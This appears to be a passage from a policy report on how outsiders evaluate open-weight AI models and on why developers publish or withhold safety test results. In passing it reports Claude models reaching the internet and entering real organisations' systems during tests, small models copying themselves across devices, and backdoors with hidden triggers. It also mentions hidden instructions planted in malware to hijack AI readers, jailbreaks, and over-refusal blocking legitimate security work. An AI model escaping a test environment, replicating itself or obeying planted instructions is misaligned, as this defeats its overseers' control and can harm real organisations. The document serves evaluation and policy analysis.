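Finally, researchers can study how the model works inside. To turn a question into an answer, a model computes a long series of intermediate numbers. A tester who runs the weights can record and change these numbers, for example to look for signs that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use or has computed an answer that it leaves out of its output. A hosted service normally returns only the finished text. AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights.

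### What outsiders cannot tell from the weights

The weights are the end product of training. They contain no record of the choices that led to them, and most of what a developer does before and after training leaves no trace in them.

| Question | Why having the weights does not settle it |
|---|---|
| What was in the training data, and what did the developer filter out? | Training turns trillions of words into one set of numbers, and different datasets can lead to similar behaviour |
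| Did test questions leak into the training data? | A high score can come from skill or from memory |
| Which safety tests did the developer run? | Running a test does not change the weights |
| How did unreleased versions behave? | They have different weights, which the developer keeps |
| What result would have stopped the release? | The threshold is a decision by people at the company |
| What does the hosted service filter? | The filters are separate software on the developer's servers |

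Testers can find some evidence about training data. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in the data, but the model may also have been trained on texts it does not reproduce. Filtering is even harder to detect, because poor answers about dangerous biology could result from careful filtering or from a generally weak training set.

Test scores may reveal little about whether a developer removed material from the training data. An outsider who compared the biology scores of gpt-oss and o4-mini would not have guessed that OpenAI had cut some of the biological data for only one of them. Outsiders cannot compare GLM-5.2's scores with its training data or methods, which *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists as undisclosed.

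Leaked test questions are a little easier to investigate, because testers can write new questions and keep them private. CAISI did this with PortBench, a software test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language. These are CAISI's scores on that test and on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
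| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |

GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. This pattern would appear if GLM-5.2's training data included the public problems, but also if the model were good at fixing bugs and bad at translating programs. The two closed models rank in opposite order on the two tests, which suggests that the tests measure rather different skills. The comparison is a good reason to distrust Z.AI's claim that GLM-5.2 is roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but someone would have to search the training data to establish that the public problems leaked into it.

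Outside tests can't show which tests the developer ran either. CAISI's results filled three gaps in Z.AI's documentation, but readers still don't know whether Z.AI had measured the same things and withheld the results. Outsiders also can't examine versions that a developer tested but never released. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended on tests of a modified version. Outsiders can modify gpt-oss themselves, but they can't check whether OpenAI made its version as dangerous as it could have.

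Filters can make a hosted service behave differently from the downloaded model, so test results for one may not apply to the other. CAISI tested the downloadable version of Z.AI's model, which is the right choice if the worry is misuse of the weights. It did not test Z.AI's own service and warned that results there could differ, especially for safeguards, so a company that pays Z.AI for access would need a separate test. Someone who tests only the service often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter. With DeepSeek-R1, filters accounted for most of the apparent safety under jailbreaks.

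### Results that arrive after the weights

Most outside tests have to begin after the developer has released the weights.

| Model | Weights | Tester | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Released 16 June 2026 | CAISI | Report dated 8 July |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July | UK AISI / CAISI | 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Due about 28 August | CAISI | 17 September |
| GLM-5.3 | Due about 28 August | Anthropic | 29 September |
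| GLM-5.3 | Due about 28 August | Irregular | Reported 29 October |

CAISI took at least three weeks to evaluate GLM-5.2, and probably longer, since its report quotes a stock-market value from 17 July. That is fast for a government evaluation but slow compared with the market, since Z.AI announced its next model less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The press was still reporting SaferAI's results for the older model in August.

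Kimi K3 is the exception. Moonshot released the model on 16 July but planned to publish the weights later, and the two institutes tested it in the meantime, publishing their results four days before the weights were due. Testing early meant using the model as Moonshot hosted it, which limited them to a selection of hacking tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. They also could not have tested a modified version without the weights. METR's review of OpenAI's methods also took place before a release, and it depended on an invitation from the developer.

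Testers' findings also have different consequences for closed and open models. Another safety organisation, FAR.AI, found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web notes that a company can patch a closed model after such a finding. Z.AI could fix the weaknesses that Anthropic found in GLM-5.3, but only in its own service and in future models.

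Test results that arrive after a model's release are still useful, because deployers can choose another model or add filters, and the developer can improve its next model. AISI also treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. If open models match the capabilities of today's closed models in four to seven months, defenders know roughly how long they have to fix their systems.

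### The cost of testing large models

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and is a 1.51-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). An Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre processors that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a tester would need eleven of them just to hold the file. CAISI used a compressed version that stores each parameter in half the space, partly because Z.AI seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then had to check that the compression had not made the model noticeably worse. Mistral's Large 4, with about a trillion parameters, would need about a third more memory than GLM-5.2 at the same precision.

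Running a test through a hosting company is much cheaper. AISI estimated the cost of one run on "The Last Ones" at the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Cost of one run | Cost of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $850 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $460 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $12 |

A university group could afford any of these. But a host may add its own filters or serve a different version, and testers who want to look inside the model or modify it freely usually need their own copy. Fine-tuning a model of this size also takes considerably more memory than running it, unless the tester trains only a small part of it. On the largest models, small organisations are therefore least able to afford the tests that depend most on open weights.

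Testing requires labor as well as computing power. Experts built AISI's simulated networks by hand, and CAISI wrote its own private questions on hacking and biology. Tests like these are valuable because developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't rerun them to check the results, even with the same weights.

### Different prompts, graders and settings

Testers can get different scores from the same weights. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench. About two weeks later, the joint report on Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining the difference. K3 scored 32%, so it ranks higher either way, but a reader who took K3's score from the joint report and GLM-5.2's from the July report would overstate K3's lead by more than two points. CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of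 differences in instructions, software and the amount of text a model may produce.

The choice of grader can matter as much. In three of Beam's biology tests, a jury of three AI models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) graded the answers, and all three were also among the models being compared. AI graders can favour answers that resemble their own, so these three may have had a small advantage. Using three graders reduces this bias but does not remove it. The tests that Beam's developer graded by exact match with a fixed answer don't have this problem.

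*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL, and found that safety results depended on the language, whether the request involved images, and the evaluation method. Testing only with English text could therefore miss a weakness that matters to a deployer in another country.

The way a tester combines results can also change how safe a model looks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 an average of 79.7 and a worst-case score of 58.0 on an index where higher scores appear to mean safer behaviour. The worst-case score is the better guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep looking for the conditions under which a model behaves worst. The average is more relevant to ordinary users.

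### When a test finds no danger

A tester who finds a dangerous ability has shown that the model has it, at least under the conditions of the test. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way, stopped too early or had bad luck.

Kimi K3's single success on "The Last Ones" shows how easily a tester could have missed it. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is:

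chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If K3's true success rate is 10%, the institutes had about a 65% chance of seeing it complete the attack at least once in ten attempts. With five attempts, the chance would have been 41%, and they would more likely have reported that K3 could not do it. For an attacker who can make a few hundred attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten is almost as useful as one that succeeds every time.

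The same reasoning applies to K3's failure to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. A model that succeeds on 7% of similar tasks would still score zero out of 41 about one time in twenty. All 41 tasks also involve the same piece of software, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against other targets.

When a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, AISI also cannot tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Better supporting software might fix the second problem, so AISI's result for GLM-5.2 could become out of date even if the weights stay the same.

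Successes should also be interpreted with some caution, because the simulated network has no staff defending it, sets off no alarms and contains a route that its designers deliberately included. UK AISI / CAISI concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it access.

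## Whether developers' safety documents are needed once the weights are public

Outsiders filled several gaps in Z.AI's documentation by testing GLM-5.2, which raises the question of what a safety report from the developer would have added. People who think such a report adds little can argue that anyone can test the weights, that safety depends on how a deployer uses the model, that most releases add little risk, or that safety reports exist mainly to reassure. Mistral's leaders have made several of these arguments, mostly to defend open release or to criticise American rivals, but they are weaker as reasons to publish less about safety tests.

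### "Anyone can test the weights"

A safety report is a company's account of its own product, and nobody has to rely on it when the weights are open. Ortiz (2026) writes in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* that users can inspect, test and run an open-weight model to judge whether it meets their needs. Mistral AI advertises Large 4 to security teams as "auditable". On this view, developers have to publish test results only when a model is closed, because outsiders can't examine it properly. If a developer's result and an independent one disagreed, most people would believe the independent one.

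Researchers who want more documentation accept much of this. Casper and colleagues credit open weights with allowing more open research and testing. They say, for example, that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

Tests of the weights reveal how a model behaves, but very little about how the developer trained it or why it approved the release. Training can matter even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it can introduce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that models with complex supply chains, as open models often have, are more prone to one party inserting a backdoor. If the trigger were a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million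 at random would almost certainly miss it. A record of whose data and whose earlier models went into the training would not rule out a backdoor, but a worried deployer could use it to decide which suppliers to investigate.

Outsiders can't check a developer's account of its training. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it had excluded a certain kind of material from the training data, but these methods currently require far too much computation for a model trained on trillions of pieces of data. The developer's account is therefore often the only evidence available. It is useful mainly because a company that puts a false statement in writing takes a risk it could avoid by saying nothing.

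Relying on outsiders also moves the cost of testing to users. AISI estimated the cost of ten runs of its simulated network attack on GLM-5.2 at $460, which is cheap for one organisation. If a thousand deployers each paid for those runs, they would spend $460,000 on results the developer could have published once, and in practice most would skip the test.

One good published evaluation can serve everyone, as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does, but this works only for models that attract a well-equipped tester. Public weights let anyone test a model but don't guarantee that anyone will test it thoroughly. For Mistral Medium 3.5, the evidence on refusals included one person's test with 30 harmful requests.

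Documentation also makes outside testing more productive. Nobody can try every way of tampering with a model, so a tester who knows which attacks the developer tried can spend a limited budget on different ones. A developer that wants public testing to replace its own reports should at least make testing easy. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers instead use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith tests of their systems' safeguards.

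### "Safety is the deployer's job"

In its post on Shieldstral, Mistral AI argues that the right answer to a question about harmful content "depends on the product, the audience, and the moment". It says no single set of harm categories is correct, because definitions of safety differ between applications. A developer who built one policy into the weights would be deciding for both a children's tutoring service and a malware laboratory. The deployer can also see how people use the product, which the developer of a downloaded model can't.

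Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, makes a similar argument about agents. According to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026), he told CNBC that companies need systems that can contain agents, because agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". He added that Mistral gives the businesses it works with systems to monitor their agents.

Deployers are probably the right people to decide what their products should allow, but they need to know what the model is like to decide well. Many of the relevant facts are the same for every product.

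| What a deployer needs to know | Does the answer depend on the product? | Who is best placed to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests the product should refuse | Yes | The deployer |
| What an agent could damage with the tools it has | Yes | The deployer |
| How often common jailbreaks get past the model's own training | Only partly | The developer, once for everyone |
| What hazardous knowledge the model has if it stops refusing | No | The developer, or a well-funded outsider |
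| Which other models' outputs it learned from | No | The developer |

A chemical manufacturer doesn't know exactly what its customers will make either, but it still sends them a safety data sheet.

Mensch's remark about agents is a good reason for developers to publish more. A team that wants to contain an agent has to anticipate the unexpected things it might do, and the developer has probably seen more of them than anyone else. A list of failures from the developer's tests would be a good starting point. Monitoring also helps, but it catches problems only once the agent is in use, and someone who downloads the weights without a contract may not get Mistral's monitoring.

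The last row of the table concerns what Chae and colleagues call the "hidden heritage problem". Developers often train a model partly on the outputs of another model. If they don't disclose this, deployers can't tell whether the model's refusals or values came from another model. This could matter to a deployer who adds a guard model as a second line of defence, because if the guard model and the main model were both trained on outputs of the same third model, the guard model could miss the requests that the main model handles badly. The deployer can't avoid such a pairing unless both developers disclose what they trained on.

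A better objection to documentation is that deployers often run modified versions of the model the developer documented. Chae and colleagues warn that safety information can get lost as people fine-tune models and upload the new versions. Even if the information is passed on, a refusal rate measured on the original may be wrong for the modified version. Dangerous-capability results should stay more accurate, because fine-tuning usually leaves a model's knowledge in place, but they may understate the danger if fine-tuning has added knowledge.

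Someone who downloads a model to misuse it also won't act as a responsible deployer. The developer decides whether to give that person the weights, so it can't leave testing for dangerous capabilities to its customers.

Developers have also done little to formally pass responsibility on to deployers. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models in their survey had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which they argue do not allow for restrictions on use. Mistral AI described Apache 2.0 as permitting use of its models "without any constraints". A deployer may therefore receive a model without the developer's test results or any binding limits on its use.

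### Refusing less and publishing less

Mistral AI's most persuasive complaint about other developers' safety measures is that refusals imposed by a model's provider "can block legitimate vulnerability research and incident response". Defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, which can mean exploiting it. Attackers increasingly jailbreak the closed models that refuse such work. If so, refusals may hold back defenders, who tend to follow the rules, more than attackers.

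Mistral also argues that a company could lose access to a hosted model in the middle of an attack. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Ortiz that defenders can't risk depending on a model that "might disappear one day, or might be too limited". Defenders can avoid that problem by running the model on their own servers, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) presents this as a main attraction of Large 4.

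Other companies share Mistral's interest in open security tools. More than 40 technology companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July and pushed back against calls to restrict access to open models, according to *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses* (Chen, 2026). Mistral was one of the alliance's first members.

If Mistral is right about all of this, some models should refuse less, and security teams should be able to download them. But that is no reason to publish less about how the developer tested those models, because publishing a result doesn't make a model refuse anything. How often a model refuses and how much its developer discloses are separate choices, and there are examples of every combination.

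| | Little published about safety tests | Detailed safety tests published |
|---|---|---|
| **Few refusals** | Mistral 7B at its release in 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, from September 2025 |
| **Many refusals of plain harmful requests** | Mistral Medium 3.5 | gpt-oss |

R1 refused only 5.6% of DeepSeek's plain test questions, but it answered many of the others safely. The entry for Medium 3.5 relies on a small test by a volunteer.

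A security team arguably needs more documentation for a model that refuses less, because the team has to set more of the limits itself. Mistral says that in its internal tests, Large 4 was useful for analysing malware. Malware can contain hidden instructions for any AI model that reads it, so the team would want to know how well Large 4 resists hijacking, which CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. The team would also want to know whether an agent told to test one server leaves neighbouring servers alone. Mistral could publish both results without making the model less willing to help.

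The two choices can still affect each other. If readers judge models mainly by refusal rates, a developer who deliberately trains a model to refuse less will look careless when it publishes the rate, so it has a reason to withhold it. It would be better to also publish the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses.

Suppose one model complies with 10% of malicious requests and refuses 2% of legitimate ones, while another complies with 1% and refuses 40%. A security team might sensibly choose the first, and a company building a public chatbot might choose the second. Mistral's evidence that closed models refuse legitimate work comes mainly from one vulnerability test. Refusal rates for a range of ordinary defensive tasks would make its case much stronger.

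### "The model adds little risk"

OpenAI and Meta have both justified open-weight releases partly by arguing that the new model would add little to the risk from existing ones. This is a good argument for most releases, since few models are more dangerous than everything already available. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. A small developer could reasonably object to spending months documenting a danger that its model probably doesn't create.

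Anthropic, which sells closed models, has taken two different positions on how risky open models are. In July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The Next Web's *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition* (2026) quotes Guillaume Princen saying in October, eight days after Mistral announced the competing product Large 4, that "by definition, there's more risk with them".

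The added risk could be small under either position. Princen's claim is most plausible as a comparison between an open model and a similar one that a company hosts and controls. Amodei's depends on whether the model is dangerous in the first place. A developer that claims its model adds little risk is comparing it with what people can already use, so a model could be more dangerous with open weights than behind an API and still add almost nothing to what attackers already have.

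The Next Web also mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers got small models to copy themselves across cheap Android TV boxes. The researchers tested only open models, so the experiment can't show how closed models would compare. The results are evidence of what some open models can do, but not of how much risk the next release would add.

To check a claim of small added risk, readers need to know which models the developer used for comparison, how each one scored on the same tests, and how large the tests were. The size of a test is easy to overlook. Meta reported that its coding model solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench and that gpt-oss-120b solved 11, which looks like a tie. If the challenges are a random sample of similar hacking tasks and each model had one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly:

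margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates, and n is the number of challenges. With rates of 25% and 27.5% on 40 challenges, the margin is about 19 percentage points. The result is compatible with Meta's model being anywhere from about 22 points worse than gpt-oss-120b at such tasks to about 17 points better. Comparing the models challenge by challenge could narrow that range, and Meta ran other tests. But a near-tie on a short test is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. Readers can calculate this range only because Meta published the numbers.

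In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own framework and without outside oversight. The last objection is slightly harsh, because METR and others reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, although they had no power to stop it. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may also have judged their releases safe, but outsiders have to trust that judgment.

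DeepSeek and Alibaba could reasonably have argued that a model about as capable as gpt-oss added little risk once gpt-oss was available. They could have supported this with OpenAI's published scores, provided they had run similar tests on their own models. But if every developer waited for someone else to publish, nobody would have recent scores to use for comparison.

The answer can also depend on the choice of test. Mistral could argue that Large 4 added little because two other open models beat it on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index. A critic could reply that Large 4 had the highest score of any model on one of the index's tests. Neither argument would settle the question without results from a modified version of the model.

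A one-page safety document might be enough for a small model that is well behind the leading models. It could give two or three dangerous-capability scores next to those of a more capable open model, along with the size of each test.

### "Safety reports are reassurance"

In June, Mensch accused American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing), according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to stop competitors from catching up. In September he told CNBC that the American debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin also quotes David Sacks, a technology adviser to the US president, who told companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic".

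Mensch and Sacks were attacking public warnings and calls for restraint, but a sceptic could easily extend their criticism to test reports. A company chooses its own safety tests, runs them in private and decides which results to publish, so luck alone will often give it something good to report. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of beating its rivals on any given safety benchmark, and its developer tries ten. If the results are independent, the chance that the model comes top at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A reader who sees only the winning benchmark will think the model unusually safe.

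Researchers who want more disclosure also worry that developers can appear safer or more open than they are. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safe by disclosing information or meeting formal targets that don't make its products much safer. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering evaluations, developers have an incentive to game the tests with superficial safeguards. They also warn of "openness washing", in which a company gets credit for being more open than it is.

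Selective reporting is a good reason to distrust a short list of flattering scores, but it does little to justify publishing nothing, which leaves out the bad results too. The same criticism applies to Mistral, which chose the benchmarks for its own chart of refusal rates.

Some disclosures are hard to explain as attempts to reassure. According to Constantin, Anthropic described three cases in July in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into organisations' real systems. The day before Mensch's interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it did not meet the company's safety standards. Critics can use these disclosures as evidence of negligence, though that doesn't show the companies disclosed everything.

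Chae and colleagues suggest several ways to make developers' reports more reliable, including outside audits, checks by the platforms that host models, and benchmarks run by the community. Developers could also list every safety test they ran, including those whose results they withheld, so readers would know whether a published score was the only result or the best of ten. METR's review of the gpt-oss tests seems to have led OpenAI to correct one of them, which is some evidence that outside review helps.

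Several people who call for better documentation also support open release. Casper and co-authors, including Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, argue for openness about methods and evaluations, "not just weights", and warn that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate power. Özcan and colleagues value open weights for giving start-ups, educators and governments access to tools they might not otherwise have, but fear that one serious case of misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. For someone who shares that fear, good safety documentation is a way to protect open release.

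It is less certain that documentation changes what people do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosures often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Nutrition labels and privacy notices are typical examples. Chae and colleagues respond that the readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That is probably true of a bank's security team, but less so of a hobbyist who downloads a popular model.

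Chae and colleagues leave open how to measure whether better documentation and clearer rules reduce misuse. They suggest comparing misuse rates for models with more and less complete documentation, but admit that it would be hard to establish cause and effect. Researchers would also struggle to measure misuse of downloaded copies.

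## The costs of disclosure: staff time, trade secrets, legal exposure and dangerous detail

A developer can agree that safety documentation is useful and still not want to produce it. Writing it takes staff time, and publishing it might help a competitor, an opposing lawyer or an attacker. How serious these drawbacks are depends largely on what the developer would disclose.

### Interviews with developers

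In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative-AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub, for 30 to 65 minutes each. They grouped the responses into themes and also read the documentation of the nine participants who gave permission. They concluded that the main obstacle for developers was uncertainty about what to document, how to evaluate and report it, and whose job it was.

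Two interviewees put real effort into sections on bias and limitations but heard almost nothing back from users. One of them picked a bias test because it was easy to run and other companies used it. He left out hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), partly because he rarely saw companies test for them.

The interviewees also doubted the available tests. One, who worked on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), complained that everyone tests on different tasks. He said some competitors report only the more lenient of the two scores on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. Another said that model builders often don't know where to start with a safety evaluation.

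Several interviewees thought that documenting risks was someone else's job. One did not report gender bias because the training data was public and he assumed someone was already checking it. This is risky when people keep modifying each other's models. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic content.

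Few of the 17 interviewees resemble the staff of a large open-weight company. Only two worked on foundation models, one of them in academia, and most of the others fine-tuned existing models. All 17 were in the United States or the European Union, so the study has no evidence from developers based in China. Its findings apply better to the many modified models on Hugging Face than to models from Alibaba or Mistral. The interviewees had also volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do.

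The interviews are still valuable because anonymous interviewees can be blunt. One asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses", which a company is unlikely to say publicly.

### Staff time and money

Safety testing takes expertise that many teams lack. One interviewee's employer had an ethics team, which tried to jailbreak the model and helped write the section on risks, the only section the developers did not write themselves. An academic team without such specialists tested its model informally and could offer little more than a general warning that models like it hallucinate.

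It can be hard to tell whether a developer lacks time or has chosen other priorities. An interviewee at a start-up that makes small, efficient models believed it was technically possible to measure hallucination and bias, but the company had decided to work on efficiency first because efficiency helps sell its models.

Writing up a test costs much less than running it. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template with their checklist for chemical and biological tests, and found when they drafted sample answers that many of its 28 criteria needed only a few sentences. Some of the criteria are alternatives, so a developer would need about 18 answers for each test, plus five about the results as a whole. For four tests:

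18 × 4 + 5 = 77 answers

At 15 minutes each, that is about 19 hours of work. Later reports should take less time, since a developer can reuse its description of who might misuse a model and how.

The tests themselves can be far more expensive, especially if a developer recruits scientists to set a human baseline, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But the checklist doesn't require one. A developer can explain why a human baseline isn't feasible and offer another comparison, such as the score of a stronger open model.

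A very small team could do less than the checklist calls for and still publish something useful. It could name the exact version it tested, list the tests and the number of questions in each, report the results with no outside filter running, and, without any extra testing, say which serious risks it did not test for.

Richer companies disclose barely more than poorer ones, which suggests that cost is not the main reason for saying little. In the transparency index's final totals, the six established technology firms average 41 points out of 100 and the seven start-ups average 40. (Wan and colleagues give a wider gap in their text, 46 to 36, but those averages don't match their published totals.) Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, scored far higher than Google, Meta and Alibaba. They also earned more points on risks and safety measures, so their lead doesn't come only from disclosures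 about training data and computing power. Writer put the total cost of building its model at $7–8 million.

Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to prepare a report on all 100 indicators, with up to two more weeks on request. One company declined because its team was too busy. Another said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

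Cost still matters to some developers. Writer and AI21 Labs have business customers who ask for information, so they may gain more from the same effort to disclose. The index also leaves out hobbyists and university groups, for whom lack of money is the most believable explanation. A company that releases dozens of models has to document each one, although versions of the same model can share much of the text. Cost is a good explanation for why a five-person team has not run a study with human experts, but it does not readily explain why Meta or Alibaba would not publish a refusal rate.

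### Trade secrets

AI companies spend heavily on finding, cleaning and combining training data, and a competitor who knew their methods could copy them. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues said his company had withdrawn datasets from public view after realising that others could make money from them. At another interviewee's company, a vice-president has to approve any dataset before publication.

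Open-weight developers have a particular reason to protect their data and training methods. Anyone can already copy the model, so these may be most of the advantage the developer has left. This may be why Mistral's policy is not to discuss its training datasets.

Facts that look harmless separately can also reveal more together. Google made this argument to Wan and colleagues when it declined to say how much computation it had used in training. A common rule of thumb shows how the inference would work. If a model uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

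training tokens ≈ total operations / (6 × parameters)

The parameter count of an open-weight model is already public, so a developer that discloses the number of operations used in training also reveals roughly how many tokens it trained on. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²⁴ operations would imply about 1.7 trillion tokens.

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, has taken the trade-secret argument to court. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public", as Simpson (2026) reports in *xAI v. Bonta*. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI's lawyers argued its appeal on 18 November,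 and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Hattingh points out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries under the same law. Both companies guard their data closely, so their summaries presumably contain little that would help a rival. They may also be too vague to help anyone else.

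xAI's argument is about training data, so a win would not necessarily justify withholding safety results. A competitor would learn very little from most safety results, especially when it can download the model and run the tests itself.

| Information | What a competitor could learn from it | A version that gives away less |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and jailbreak rates of the released weights | Nothing it could not measure | Not needed |
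| Dangerous-capability scores | Little, unless the test itself is valuable | The scores without the questions |
| Names of outside testers | Almost nothing about training | Not needed |
| The result that would have stopped the release | Little about training | Not needed |
| What the developer removed from the training data | Something about its sources and filters | The subjects removed, and the share of the data |
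| How the developer trained the model to refuse | Possibly a lot | Test results before and after that training |

OpenAI and Anthropic already separate the two kinds of information. Each earned at most three of the index's 34 points for disclosing data, computing power and other inputs, but did much better on risks and safety measures. Anthropic described information as proprietary on 27 of the index's 100 indicators but still published the results of its risk tests.

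Data filtering is the hardest case for disclosure, because a full account of what a developer removed would also describe what it had collected. For gpt-oss, OpenAI compromised by describing how it had cut the biological data but not listing its sources.

### Legal exposure

A developer that publishes a known failure may supply evidence for a later lawsuit against it. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave usable instructions for a crime in 5% of tests, and releases the model anyway. If someone then uses such instructions to commit the crime, the victim's lawyer can use the report to show that the developer knew of the risk. A developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know. If courts treated the second developer more leniently, they would discourage companies from testing as well as from publishing.

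Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits helps explain why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. They also think copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Tang and colleagues have more direct evidence on copyright from an interviewee who said that some of his training data was copyrighted and that distributing it could lead to legal trouble. Developers in this position may state the size of a dataset but leave out details that could reveal a violation. The risk to them is real, but it is a weak argument for secrecy, since a copyright owner would say that finding violations is one of the reasons to require disclosure.

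Publishing most safety results also adds little copyright risk. A company worried about where its training data came from can publish a jailbreak rate without telling copyright owners anything useful. Tests of whether a model reproduces copyrighted text are an exception, but DeepSeek published the results of such a test for R1.

Withholding test results may protect a developer less than it expects, because a court may order it to hand over its internal records. Hiding a problem can then look worse than the problem itself. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. If a developer publishes a warning, deployers can take precautions, and the developer can later point out that it warned them.

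Some developers rely on disclaimers instead. One interviewee's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card so that people would know "we are not liable for anything". Another interviewee wanted a licence under which the developer takes no responsibility for what users do, and doubted that documentation prevents any risk. A general disclaimer may help in court, but deployers learn nothing from it about how the model fails.

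Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbors", legal protections for people who do safety research or audits in good faith and follow established practices. Protecting developers who publish their own test results would be harder. If the protection were too broad, a company could disclose a serious danger, release the weights anyway and escape liability for the harm. A narrower rule might stop claimants from using the act of publishing against a developer but still let them challenge the decision to release the weights.

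### Dangerous detail

Some findings should stay private. The questions and answers in a biology test could help someone build a weapon, and a description of an especially capable model could attract people who want to misuse it.

Publicly describing a jailbreak is riskier for an open-weight model because the developer can't first patch the copies people have downloaded. A detailed account of a tampering evaluation could also serve as instructions for removing the safeguards.

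But attackers who have the weights can run their own tests. If publishing a model's score would be dangerous, the developer should probably not release the weights. Developers also seem comfortable publishing some worrying scores that make a product look good, as Mistral did with Large 4's hacking results.

Most of a safety report needs no dangerous detail. A refusal rate is only a number, and a tester's name gives an attacker no technical help. Developers can redact the examples they include. To show how, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a mock biology question that asks for a way to enhance an unnamed trait of an unnamed pathogen in a laboratory with a stated level of equipment. The sample answer omits the procedure but gives its approximate length, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty. Readers can judge how demanding the test is without learning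 any of the biology.

The weakness of redaction is that the company usually decides what to remove. Readers can't tell, for example, whether the cut OpenAI requested in METR's account of the gpt-oss review protected the public or the company.

Sharing the full material with an outsider in confidence helps with this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out several levels at which a company could tell evaluators about its safeguards:

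| Level of sharing | What evaluators receive |
|---|---|
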